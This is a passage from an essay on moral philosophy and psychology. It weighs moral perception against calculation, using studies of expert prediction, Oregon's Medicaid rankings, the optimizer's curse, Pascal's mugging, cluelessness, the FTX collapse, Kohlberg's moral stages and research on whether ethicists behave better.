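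Batson's experiment supports Bloom's warning about partiality, but it is weaker evidence for calculation. The objective listeners did better without adding anything up. They left the waiting list as it was, and a simple rule about waiting your turn would have led to the same decision. The experiment also doesn't show that people would be fairer with no empathy at all. The charity itself probably wouldn't exist if nobody felt empathy for sick children.

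### Experts and formulas

People also treat similar cases differently from one day to the next. This is hard to notice in ordinary life, but researchers see it when they compare experts with formulas.

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. In one, counsellors predicted the grades of new university students after interviewing them and looking at their test scores and other records. A formula that used only each student's rank at school and aptitude test score predicted the grades at least as well. In nearly all of the studies, the formula predicted as well as the experts or better.

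William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger analysis in 2000, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would offend again. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on how the researchers analysed the results, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview, which suggests that meeting people does not always improve our judgement of them.

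Unaided judgement goes wrong partly because it is inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from a personality test which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated the clinician's judgements. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighed the test results in the same way for every patient.

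Suppose, using invented figures, that a parole officer's usual way of weighing the evidence would give predictions that correlate .5 with what prisoners later do. Because she is sometimes tired or distracted, her actual predictions correlate only .8 with those. If her lapses are random, her actual predictions correlate .5 × .8 = .4 with what prisoners do. The predictions of a formula that copied her usual method would still correlate .5.

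Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the prediction. People are good at noticing such facts, and no formula can include every possible accident. But many cases feel exceptional when they aren't, and experts who overrule a formula whenever a case feels exceptional tend to lose the advantage of using it.

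None of these studies shows that people can use a formula to choose a goal. The researchers scored each prediction against an outcome somebody had already chosen, such as grades or recovery. A medical school can use past records to predict which applicants will get the best marks or which will work in poor districts, but it can't use them to decide which of these outcomes to aim for.

People who agree on a prediction can still disagree about what is right. Suppose a formula correctly gives a prisoner a 30 per cent chance of committing another crime. If the parole board thinks releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as holding someone who wouldn't, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from release and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from holding him, so it should keep him in prison. If the board thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the losses are 0.3 and 0.7, and it should release him. A researcher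 could build a formula that imitated the board's past decisions, as Goldberg did with the clinicians, and it would be more consistent than the board. But if the board had always treated prisoners from one part of town more harshly, the formula would recommend harsher treatment for them even more consistently.

### What a just person would have seen

A defender of moral perception can say that these experiments tested the wrong people, or tested suitable people in the wrong state of mind. The participants were mostly students, shoppers and internet users filling in questionnaires. Weil and Murdoch thought that attention was difficult, and neither expected people to manage it in ten minutes. In Batson's experiment, the researchers told participants whose feelings to imagine. A just person would also have thought about the children ahead of Sheri on the list, so on this view the participants'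 mistake was that they attended to too few children, not that they attended too much to Sheri.

This is a good answer to Batson's experiment, but the same answer can easily be given to any experiment. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, argues that McDowell, who attributes moral faults to failures of seeing, offers no outside standard for telling who sees correctly. On Cadilha's reading, McDowell thinks we learn to see moral reasons through a good upbringing and have only our own judgement to tell us whether we have seen them. If a much-admired nurse preferred the small refugee camp, a defender of this view could always say that she wasn't fully just.

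To test the reply, researchers would have to decide who the good perceivers are before seeing their answers. They might ask hospital staff which colleagues best understand what patients need, and then give those colleagues the question about the three diseases, one disease at a time. None of the experiments described here chose people in this way. In the charity study, however, the 28 per cent of students who demanded the same number of lives for every disease had a median answer of only 100, so the most consistent students also seemed to value each life most. This is a hint that the defence may be right, but $10 million for 100 lives is exactly $100,000 a life, and some of those students may have reached their answer by dividing.

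Researchers could also test the reply by repeating Batson's experiment and asking some listeners to imagine Sheri's feelings and then those of each child ahead of her. If the reply is right, these listeners should leave the list unchanged about as often as those told to stay objective did, or more often.

Some evidence suggests that presentation affects how large a loss seems. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars. Impressions grew much more slowly than the tolls, so a war with ten times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. When people read the same losses already converted to deaths per day, their impressions grew almost exactly in proportion to the numbers, though nobody had asked them to calculate.

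A decision-maker may also lack the time to attend to each person. The minister might manage to think properly about each of the eight sick children. But giving one minute to each of the 4,500 refugees whom a water programme would save would take her 75 hours, and she would still have to consider the people whom the other programmes would save. Kanwal and colleagues point out that anyone with limited resources has to group people together to take so many into account, and must then treat everyone in the same group alike. There is no other way to include so many people, although Weil warned against seeing a sufferer as a unit in a collection.

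A just minister would probably realise this and ask her staff for the figures, as a defender could point out. But if she perceives that she needs a calculation, her perception can't also be a reason to think she could do without one.

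## Where calculation goes wrong

The figures the minister's staff bring her can also mislead her, either by leaving out something important or by containing errors that push her towards the wrong programme. Some critics also think that calculating makes people more selfish.

### Oregon's list

In the late 1980s, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, to everyone below the poverty line. It could afford this only by covering fewer treatments, so a commission set out to rank treatments. More than a thousand people came to public meetings to say what they valued in health care, and others rated by telephone how bad various symptoms would be.

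The commission began with a standard method that, as Hadorn describes it in *Oregon priority setting process*, divides the cost of each treatment by its expected health benefit. The treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit rank highest, and the state pays for them in order until the money runs out. Two early advocates of the method, Milton Weinstein and William Stason, wrote that it gets the greatest possible expected benefit from a fixed budget.

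Oregon's commission scored each treatment's benefit on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, then multiplied the score by the number of years the benefit would last. Its first list, published in 1990, included these three treatments.

| Treatment | Benefit | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119.10 | 371 |
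| Splints for a painful jaw | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $123.10 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123.40 | 377 |

People were appalled that the list ranked capping a tooth above an appendectomy, which saves lives, and the commission withdrew it. But the arithmetic was right. Anyone who compared one capped tooth with one appendectomy had misread the list, which ranked treatments by benefit for the money spent. The price of one appendectomy would pay for about 150 capped teeth, which together produce 48 units of benefit, while the appendectomy produces a little under 47.

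Many people would still save the life after reading the list correctly, just as Scanlon's engineers should free Jones however many viewers miss the match. David Hadorn, a physician, argued in 1991 that the list conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person from death whenever we can. The formula did not account for this. He thought the public would accept a plan for rationing care only if it respected the rule.

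Another physician, David Eddy, put much of the blame on the data, and he had a point. If the benefit of capping a tooth had been 0.07 instead of 0.08, each unit of benefit would have cost $136, and the appendectomy would have come first. A telephone survey can't measure benefits that finely. But more accurate figures could just as easily have moved tooth capping further up the list. They also wouldn't have satisfied people who thought that no number of teeth should come before a life, because those people objected to the comparison itself.

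A better reply for defenders of calculation is to add the missing consideration to the sum. If the commission had given triple weight to benefits for people who would otherwise die, a unit of benefit from an appendectomy would have cost about $41, far less than one from capping a tooth. Since 2022, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has similarly given up to 1.7 times the usual weight to benefits for people with the most severe illnesses. This answers people who think the original list undervalued lives, but not those who agree with Scanlon, because triple weight only raises the number of capped teeth that outweigh a life from about 150 to about 440. Someone also had to see that the original list looked wrong before anyone could correct it.

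The commission instead sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, putting treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery at the top. The commissioners then moved individual treatments that still seemed out of place. Appendix removal rose almost to the top. Hadorn notes that cost no longer directly affected the ranking.

Leaving out cost can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose one treatment costs $100,000 and gives a dying patient 20 more years, and another costs $1,000 and gives a different patient 19. Ranking by benefit alone puts the expensive treatment first, though the same money would save a hundred people with the cheaper one.

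In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's new list, partly because the survey behind it seemed to treat life with a disability as worth less than life without one. People who have never used a wheelchair may badly misjudge what it's like to live with one. The state dropped the survey scores and won approval the following year.

### The highest estimate

Even a calculation that includes everything relevant will contain errors. These errors don't average out for the option somebody chooses, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. A programme can come top of the minister's list because it's good or because her staff overestimated it, and the programmes they underestimated are further down, where she won't pick them.

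*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who take estimates of their options' value at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

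The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to rank first on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their figures for this effect because their simulation contained a mistake. People who calculate also have to watch for errors that aren't random.

The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average for similar options, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. Suppose past health programmes have saved an average of 1 life per £10,000, with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call this starting expectation a prior. The staff estimate that programme A will save 10 lives per £10,000, but their methods are crude and the error has a standard deviation of 3. They estimate that programme B will save 3 lives per £10,000, and the error has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

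If errors and true values both follow the usual bell curve, the best corrected estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where w = (prior SD)² / [(prior SD)² + (error SD)²].

For A, w is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 lives. For B, w is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 lives. The minister should choose B, although A's original estimate was more than three times as high. Given the record of the other programmes, it would be very surprising if A really saved 10 lives, and a crude study is only weak evidence that it does.

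More calculation can therefore correct this fault, but the answer depends on the prior. If past programmes had varied more, with a standard deviation of 3, the corrected estimates would be 5.5 for A and about 2.9 for B, and A would rank higher after all. The two are equal when the standard deviation is 1.5. Someone therefore has to decide which past programmes resemble these two, and a minister who includes vaccination campaigns may get a different answer from one who counts only rural clinics.

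Good records make that decision easier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper that the post's author co-wrote a year later. This method uses the spread of results across many options to help set the prior. It works well for a government that has tried 200 programmes, but poorly for someone considering a kind of project that nobody has attempted.

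People who never calculate face the same curse. A manager who hires whichever candidate impressed her most at interview will, on average, overestimate the person she hires. She is less likely to correct for this than someone who calculates, because she has no record of how far off her impressions usually are.

### Pascal's mugging

Estimates are least reliable for very unlikely events, and expected value can give these events enormous importance. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

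Suppose a stranger stops the minister outside her office and asks for £10,000, which she could otherwise use to save two people. He says he has magical powers and will use them to save a quadrillion people in another universe. She puts the chance that he's telling the truth at one in a trillion. A quadrillion divided by a trillion is 1,000, so giving him the money saves 1,000 people in expectation. If she decides her estimate was a million times too high, he can promise to save a million times as many people.

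Almost nobody thinks she should pay. Yudkowsky has said that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money. It is hard to explain what has gone wrong without implying that engineers should ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear accident.

One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If the chance that the stranger can save N people is never more than 1 in N, the expected value never exceeds one life. The minister should then keep the money for the two people she can save. She distrusted the estimate for programme A for the same reason. The reply seems right about strangers in the street, but probabilities need not always fall this quickly.

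Another reply is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point saving more people adds almost nothing. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's premise that each life adds as much as the last. A third reply is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. But if a factory's fumes give each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, about ten will die, and a regulator who ignored each person's risk would miss all ten deaths. She could apply the threshold to the whole factory instead, but then she might ignore the risks from a thousand smaller factories because each falls below it.

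Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that no theory avoids trouble here. Suppose the minister can certainly save 1,000 people, and someone offers her a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 instead. The swap seems worth taking, and so does each later one that multiplies the number by ten and cuts her chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value. After 2,300 swaps, her chance of saving anybody is less than one in ten billion. She must either refuse a swap that seems worth taking, accept the final gamble, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

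This puzzle also applies to people who don't calculate, since it uses only comparisons that most people would make by instinct. But someone who relies on judgement is unlikely ever to encounter it, whereas someone who habitually multiplies probabilities by payoffs can talk herself into the final gamble. A sensible person who calculates will ask where a small probability came from. The minister made hers up on the spot, while the engineer can get hers from records of how often valves and pumps fail.

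### Effects nobody can foresee

The British philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that even ordinary calculations leave out nearly all of an act's consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim of compassion, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and the rest of us are in much the same position, because anything that affects who is born will affect everything those people and their descendants do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), he concluded that the consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean".

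In *Cluelessness*, Greaves shows that even small acts can affect who is born. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and everyone you later get in the way of. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting differences in the child's life will probably be much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

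Greaves explains that such effects don't cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. If an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as large as the good you intended and equally likely to be good or bad, their total will on average be about 80 times as large as that good, in one direction or the other. So we can hardly be more than 50 per cent confident that any act will turn out better than the alternative. If the right decision were simply the one that turned out best, calculation and moral perception would each find it about half the time.

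Greaves replies that the minister needs only expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally probable story in which *not* helping her does. These stories contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so helping has the higher expected value because the old lady crosses safely.

Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, it seems to give a probability of one half that the book is red, because it either is or isn't, but one in ten if you divide the possibilities into ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in this general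 form, but points out that people rightly use some version of it whenever they bet on an unfamiliar coin, and that doctors rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials. The stories about the old lady match each other as exactly as heads and tails do.

Some cases don't have this symmetry. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators have ranked it highly because the nets save young children cheaply. Saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children parents decide to have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad. These arguments are of quite different kinds, so one can't assume they balance out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

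Suppose a programme saves 1,000 children, and its effects through population are either as good as saving 3,000 more lives or as bad as losing 3,000. If there is a 30 per cent chance that these effects are bad, the expected value is 1,000 + 0.7 × 3,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = 2,200 lives. If the chance is 70 per cent, the expected value is −200. An honest expert might be unable to say where between 30 and 70 per cent the probability lies.

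An expert who insists on a single probability will get an answer, but another expert with the same evidence may get the opposite one. Greaves explores keeping the whole range of probabilities instead, which requires a rule for what people may do when the range supports both options. A liberal rule permits both giving and not giving. A stricter rule forbids any act that some probability in the range counts against, so it forbids both and gives a potential donor little help. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that, on an approach of this kind, someone concerned only with doing good may have no duty to prefer the malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children in rich countries.

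Philosophers still disagree about how far the problem reaches. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so people are more clueless than she thinks. Even helping an old lady may lengthen her life, and longer lives have systematic effects on a country's pensions and hospitals. Joanna Burch-Brown is more hopeful. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), she uses statistical theory to argue that people have good reason to follow some patterns of action because they tend to have better consequences. For example, preventing disease has presumably done more good than harm so far, but that record can't settle whether it will in a much more crowded world.

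Lenman meant his argument as an objection to consequentialism, but Greaves thinks it affects every plausible moral theory, because they all give consequences some weight. A nurse who attends closely to the child in front of her won't feel clueless, but she isn't any better informed about the child's descendants. She can ignore them with a clear conscience only if she thinks she's responsible mainly for what she can see, which is a moral claim she can't establish by attending to the child.

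### What calculating does to people

Many people think that managers who put a price on lives stop caring about them. They most often cite the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. In the usual story, Ford calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer design.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that much of this is a myth. Ford had written the famous memo for a federal regulator, about fuel leaks when cars roll over. It covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, not just the Pinto. It compared a cost of $137 million with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, which it valued at just under $50 million. The memo took its figure for the value of a life, about $200,000, from the regulator. At about $690,000 a life, the safer design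 would have been worth its cost. A defender of calculation can therefore argue that the memo set the value of a life too low. Critics worry more about how writing such memos every day affects the people who do it.

Wang, Zhong and Murnighan tested this worry in five experiments in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset* (2014). *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (Association for Psychological Science, 2014) describes the first, in which students read either a lesson on calculating the value of investments or a short history of the industrial revolution. Each then received $10 to divide with an anonymous stranger. The students who had read about investments were more than three times as likely to keep it all. In the second experiment, students could lie to another player to get more money, and those who had done calculations lied twice as often.

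These ratios could describe a rise from 2 to 6 per cent or from 20 to 60, so they don't show how large the increase was in percentage points. Participants may also have learned more than arithmetic from the investment lesson. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that people acted more in their own interest in similar games after a brief economics lesson that assumed everyone is self-interested. Wang, Zhong and Murnighan partly addressed this problem by giving other participants ordinary maths problems from a university entrance test. Those participants also behaved more selfishly than people who had done verbal problems, though TABLE, a website about food research, reports that the effect was smaller.

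The researchers thought that calculating had encouraged utilitarian judgements and dulled people's emotions. But utilitarianism doesn't require anyone to keep the $10, because it counts the stranger's happiness as much as the student's. Students who kept everything were at most calculating their own gain.

The last experiment tried to counter the effect by having some participants choose photographs of families before they did the calculations, to remind them of other people. In the highlights that TABLE reprints, the researchers say that such a prompt can limit the effect, but according to the Association for Psychological Science, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

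Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments exactly. FORRT's *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* lists replications of 16 studies from the journal that published these experiments, but none of this study. Of the 16, five held up, eight failed and three had mixed results. Researchers often choose to replicate findings they already doubt, so half is probably too high a failure rate for the journal as a whole. Still, the failures are a reason not to rely heavily on one paper.

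Related studies have found smaller or less clear effects. In *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people in China to write either in support of calculating the value of relationships or about the city of Hangzhou. They then imagined being stuck at the back of a training course where they couldn't hear. A colleague offered to swap their seat with that of someone at the front, who would then have the same trouble. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to accept averaged 5.02 among people who had written in support of calculation and 4.22 among those who had written about Hangzhou, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

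Nobody in that experiment did any arithmetic, and no one actually lost a seat. The first group had just written in favour of treating relationships as a matter of costs and benefits, so it isn't surprising that they were more willing to benefit at someone else's expense. The researchers warn that the task may have encouraged rationalisation more generally.

Morton, Ou and Qin (2018), in *Does Analytical Thinking Reduce Prosocial Behavior?*, came closer to separating hard thinking from self-interest. Their 216 decision-makers were Muslim students in Yinchuan, China. Some first spent up to 20 minutes on 15 puzzles that had nothing to do with money or morals. Groups of three then voted on whether each member should give up part of a payment to help a poor student at the same university. The puzzles reduced generous votes by 7 to 10 per cent. Almost all of the fall came when the poor student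 was Han Chinese rather than Muslim.

If that result is right, hard thinking made these students less generous to outsiders, but not more selfish in general. That is still worrying, because people often recommend calculation as a cure for favouring one's own group. But across 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people, pushing people towards intuition and away from deliberation made almost no difference on average to how generous they were. None of these studies followed people who calculate for a living, so they can't show how years of writing memos would affect someone.

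### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known recent example of a calculating person behaving badly is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had said he wanted to get rich in order to give the money away, and he was a celebrity in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

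Some critics blamed expected value. Earlier in 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to play and to keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.2 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is only about 1 in 840. The usual argument for taking favourable gambles is that they even out over a long series. Here a single loss ends the series, so the chance of losing everything rises with each round he plays.

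Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into that view. Her testimony suggests that he was following his theory and that the theory itself was at fault.

Effective altruists replied that Sam Bankman-Fried had ignored their principles. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who had encouraged him to earn money for charity, pointed out that its leading writers had long warned against doing harm for the sake of good ends. A proper calculation would also have included customers' lost savings and the damage to every cause he supported. At his sentencing, the judge described him as regretting a very bad bet on his chances of getting caught, which suggests that he had underestimated the risk.

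He may not have been trying to do good at all. Soon after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said it had. He later said she had misunderstood him.

Suppose, though, that he meant well and could secretly bet his customers' deposits. Suppose also, to use invented figures, that success would do 10 units of good and failure 50 units of harm. If the chance of failure is 20 per cent, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and he should leave the money alone. If he puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected value is 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, and he should take the bet. Effective altruists can fairly point out that the bet has a negative expected value whenever the chance of failure is above about one in six. It is also fair for critics to reply that the person estimating that chance wants to place the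 bet, and that his run of success makes failure hard for him to imagine.

Hare would have told him not to calculate, but to keep a firm rule against taking other people's money. An honest accountant of the kind McDowell's theory describes would not have needed that advice, because she would never have seen the deposits as money she could bet.

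## Whether reasoning ability or attentiveness makes people act better

Sam Bankman-Fried had a physics degree and was very good at working out odds, but these did not keep him honest. His case is consistent with the view of Lawrence Kohlberg, who devised the Heinz dilemma. Kohlberg claimed that people need formal logical thought before they can make moral judgements from principles, but that someone with excellent logical ability might still reason about right and wrong at the level of a ten-year-old.

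### Logic and the moral stages

Kohlberg took his account of logic from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that children between about seven and eleven can reason logically about real objects, an ability he called concrete operations. In adolescence they begin to reason about possibilities too, and can work systematically through every combination of causes, which he called formal operations. In a typical test, people choose which of two bags gives the better chance of drawing a red ball, one with 3 red balls out of 5 or one with 5 out of 10. A child who only counts red balls picks the second bag, while someone who can compare proportions picks the first.

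Kohlberg thought each moral stage required a certain level of logic. *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym* (Czyżowska, 2013), a Polish review of the research, describes how he matched the stages to levels of logic.

| Moral stage | What the person can do | Logic required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | See that other people have their own interests, and trade favours with them | Concrete operations |
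| 3 | See herself as others see her, and try to be a good friend or daughter | The beginnings of formal operations |
| 4 | Think of society as a system that depends on its laws | Early formal operations |
| 5 | Judge those laws by values she thinks hold everywhere | Fully developed formal operations |

The claim is consistent with any number of logical people reasoning badly about morality. It would be false only if some people reached a moral stage without the matching logic, so researchers can test it by looking for such people.

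One study looked for them among 20 males and 6 females, and concluded that formal thought was necessary but not sufficient for principled moral reasoning, as Kohlberg had said. But 26 people are too few to settle it. Suppose 20 of them could think formally and 4 reasoned from principles. Even if the two abilities had nothing to do with each other, all 4 would be among the 20 about a third of the time. (These two figures are invented.)

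Sujjavanich (1977), in *Developmental Education and Teacher Training*, tested 75 trainee teachers on problems about proportions and probabilities and on Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, and found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores. Kohlberg's claim that logical reasoning is necessary for moral development could still be true, because a necessary condition needn't correlate strongly with what depends on it. Nearly all professional basketball players can run, for example, but most people who can run don't play professionally. Most of the trainees had reached early formal thought and were between moral stages 3 and 4, so the study could provide little evidence about Kohlberg's claim regarding stage 5.

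Moral scores correlated .33 with results on the SAT, an American university entrance test. SAT results therefore account for about 11 per cent of the variation in moral scores, and the correlation might reflect vocabulary as much as logical ability.

Sujjavanich also describes two earlier studies that supported Kohlberg, one of children aged 5 to 15 and one of two groups of adolescent girls. *Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally Advanced Adults*, a later study of 100 secondary school teachers, found that those with higher moral scores tended to do better on some very advanced logical tasks. Teachers with a scientific background did not score significantly higher on moral reasoning than those with a humanities background.

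The best evidence comes from attempts to teach moral reasoning. Czyżowska reports that the lessons helped only pupils who had already reached the level of logic that the next moral stage was supposed to require. This is more persuasive than a correlation because it shows who improved. It still doesn't show that logic caused the improvement, since pupils who are ahead in logic are probably ahead in other ways that help them learn.

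### What the moral scale rewards

A more serious problem with all these studies is that the test itself requires abstract reasoning. To score at stage 4, a person has to talk about society as a system. To score at stage 5, she has to consider laws that her society might have had instead, and explain which values would justify them. Both require reasoning about possibilities, which is roughly what Piaget meant by formal thought. Researchers would therefore find that formal thought is necessary for moral development even if people needed it only to score well on the test.

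The circularity in Kohlberg's research was partly deliberate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, researchers in his tradition used concepts from moral philosophy to design the dilemmas and define the scoring categories. Critics complained that the results then seemed to confirm Kant's ethics and count against rival theories. Rest and his colleagues also objected that the interview favoured articulate people.

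Kohlberg's claim has some empirical content. People might have learned to reason abstractly about justice before they could do so about bags of balls, but the evidence suggests that they mostly don't. Czyżowska's own research on adults also found that logical ability matters for the kind of reasoning about care that Gilligan described, although she says this needs more study. But a care scale that scores what people say can reward articulate people in the same way.

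The research supports the modest conclusion that abstract moral reasoning requires abstract reasoning. In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of whether people who reason this way also behave better. Most found that people with more advanced moral reasoning behaved somewhat better, but the studies couldn't show whether the reasoning was responsible.

### What people who are good with numbers do better

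Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, is closer to what a defender of calculation has in mind. Psychologists often study it alongside cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known test of reflection, people must work out the price of a ball when a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

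People who do well on such puzzles make fewer errors in many other decisions, and psychologists have usually said this is because these people check their intuitions. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, pointed out that the puzzles also require arithmetic. They separated checking from arithmetic by looking at wrong answers. Someone who says 10 cents hasn't checked, while someone who says 20 cents has probably resisted the obvious answer but can't do the sum.

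In the first study, 1,413 people estimated how likely various things were to happen to them. Some questions were opposites, so a person who gave himself an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a car accident for five years and a 40 per cent chance of having one would contradict himself. People who were better with numbers made fewer of these errors. Once the researchers accounted for that ability, the habit of checking explained nothing more. A second study found the same for choices involving real money and for people's reports of their own finances.

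Earlier work by Peters found that numerate people are also less affected by framing, or how the same facts are described. A minister who approves a vaccine that "works for 90 per cent of patients" but rejects one that "fails 10 per cent" has made a mistake that could lead to deaths, and a numerate minister is less likely to make it. Still, most of these studies concern money and personal risk. They show that numerate people make fewer errors, which helps people with bad aims as well as good ones.

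Studies conflict on whether numerate people also judge evidence on contested issues more fairly. The experiments often use a table of figures that is easy to misread. For example, a table might show that emissions fell in 150 of 200 towns with strict rules and in 90 of 100 towns without them. At a glance the rules seem to work, because 150 is more than 90, but emissions fell in 75 per cent of the towns with rules and 90 per cent of the others. Somebody who likes the rules may stop at the first impression, while somebody who dislikes them has a reason to work out the percentages.

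Some researchers have found that this bias is worse among numerate people, perhaps because they are better at finding the calculation that suits them. Others have found that numerate people are equally biased or less so. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, tested 556 people in Britain and then another 1,198. Each person judged two invented studies, one showing that stricter regulations reduced emissions and the other that they increased them. People tended to interpret the figures in line with their existing views on such regulations, and numerate people did this as much as everyone else. But numerate people were less likely to give the same answer about both studies, whose results were opposite.

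Numeracy therefore seems to help people read evidence without making them less partisan about it. The experiments on a calculative mindset tested how people behave just after doing sums. Numeracy is a lasting ability, so those experiments don't show that numerate people are cold or selfish.

### Whether ethics professors behave better

If careful reasoning about morality improved people's behaviour, we would expect ethics professors, who do it for a living, to behave better than other academics. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares the two groups on 18 measures. Over several years, the American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust searched library catalogues for missing books, counted cups abandoned in conference rooms, sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, and surveyed professors about their lives. The table gives some of the results.

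| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't answer a student's email | 38% | 41% |
| Didn't pay the conference fee | 26% | 24% |
| Left a cup behind | 17% | 18% |
| Let the door slam during a talk | 18% | 24% |
| Hadn't spoken to their mother for over a month | 10% | 11% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Gave less than 3% of their income to charity | 34% | 58% |

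The figures for cups and doors cover everyone who attended sessions on ethics or on other subjects, and the last three rows are self-reported. Ethics books were also more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries (8.5 per cent against 5.7), though nobody knows who took them.

Across all the measures combined, ethicists did the worse thing 20.8 per cent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 per cent. The margin of error for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any average difference on these measures is probably tiny.

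The one large difference was that ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did. This is limited evidence that ethicists are especially generous, because professors outside philosophy reported giving about as much as the ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the professors that they would donate $10 to charity for each survey returned. Only the other philosophers were detectably more likely to reply when offered this.

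Ethicists had stricter opinions. Sixty per cent of them said that regularly eating mammals was bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, only 8 points fewer than the professors outside philosophy, and that difference could have been chance. These ethicists weren't necessarily hypocrites, because they might all have been among the 40 per cent who didn't call it bad. But across all the behaviours in the survey, ethicists' opinions matched their conduct no more closely than other professors' did.

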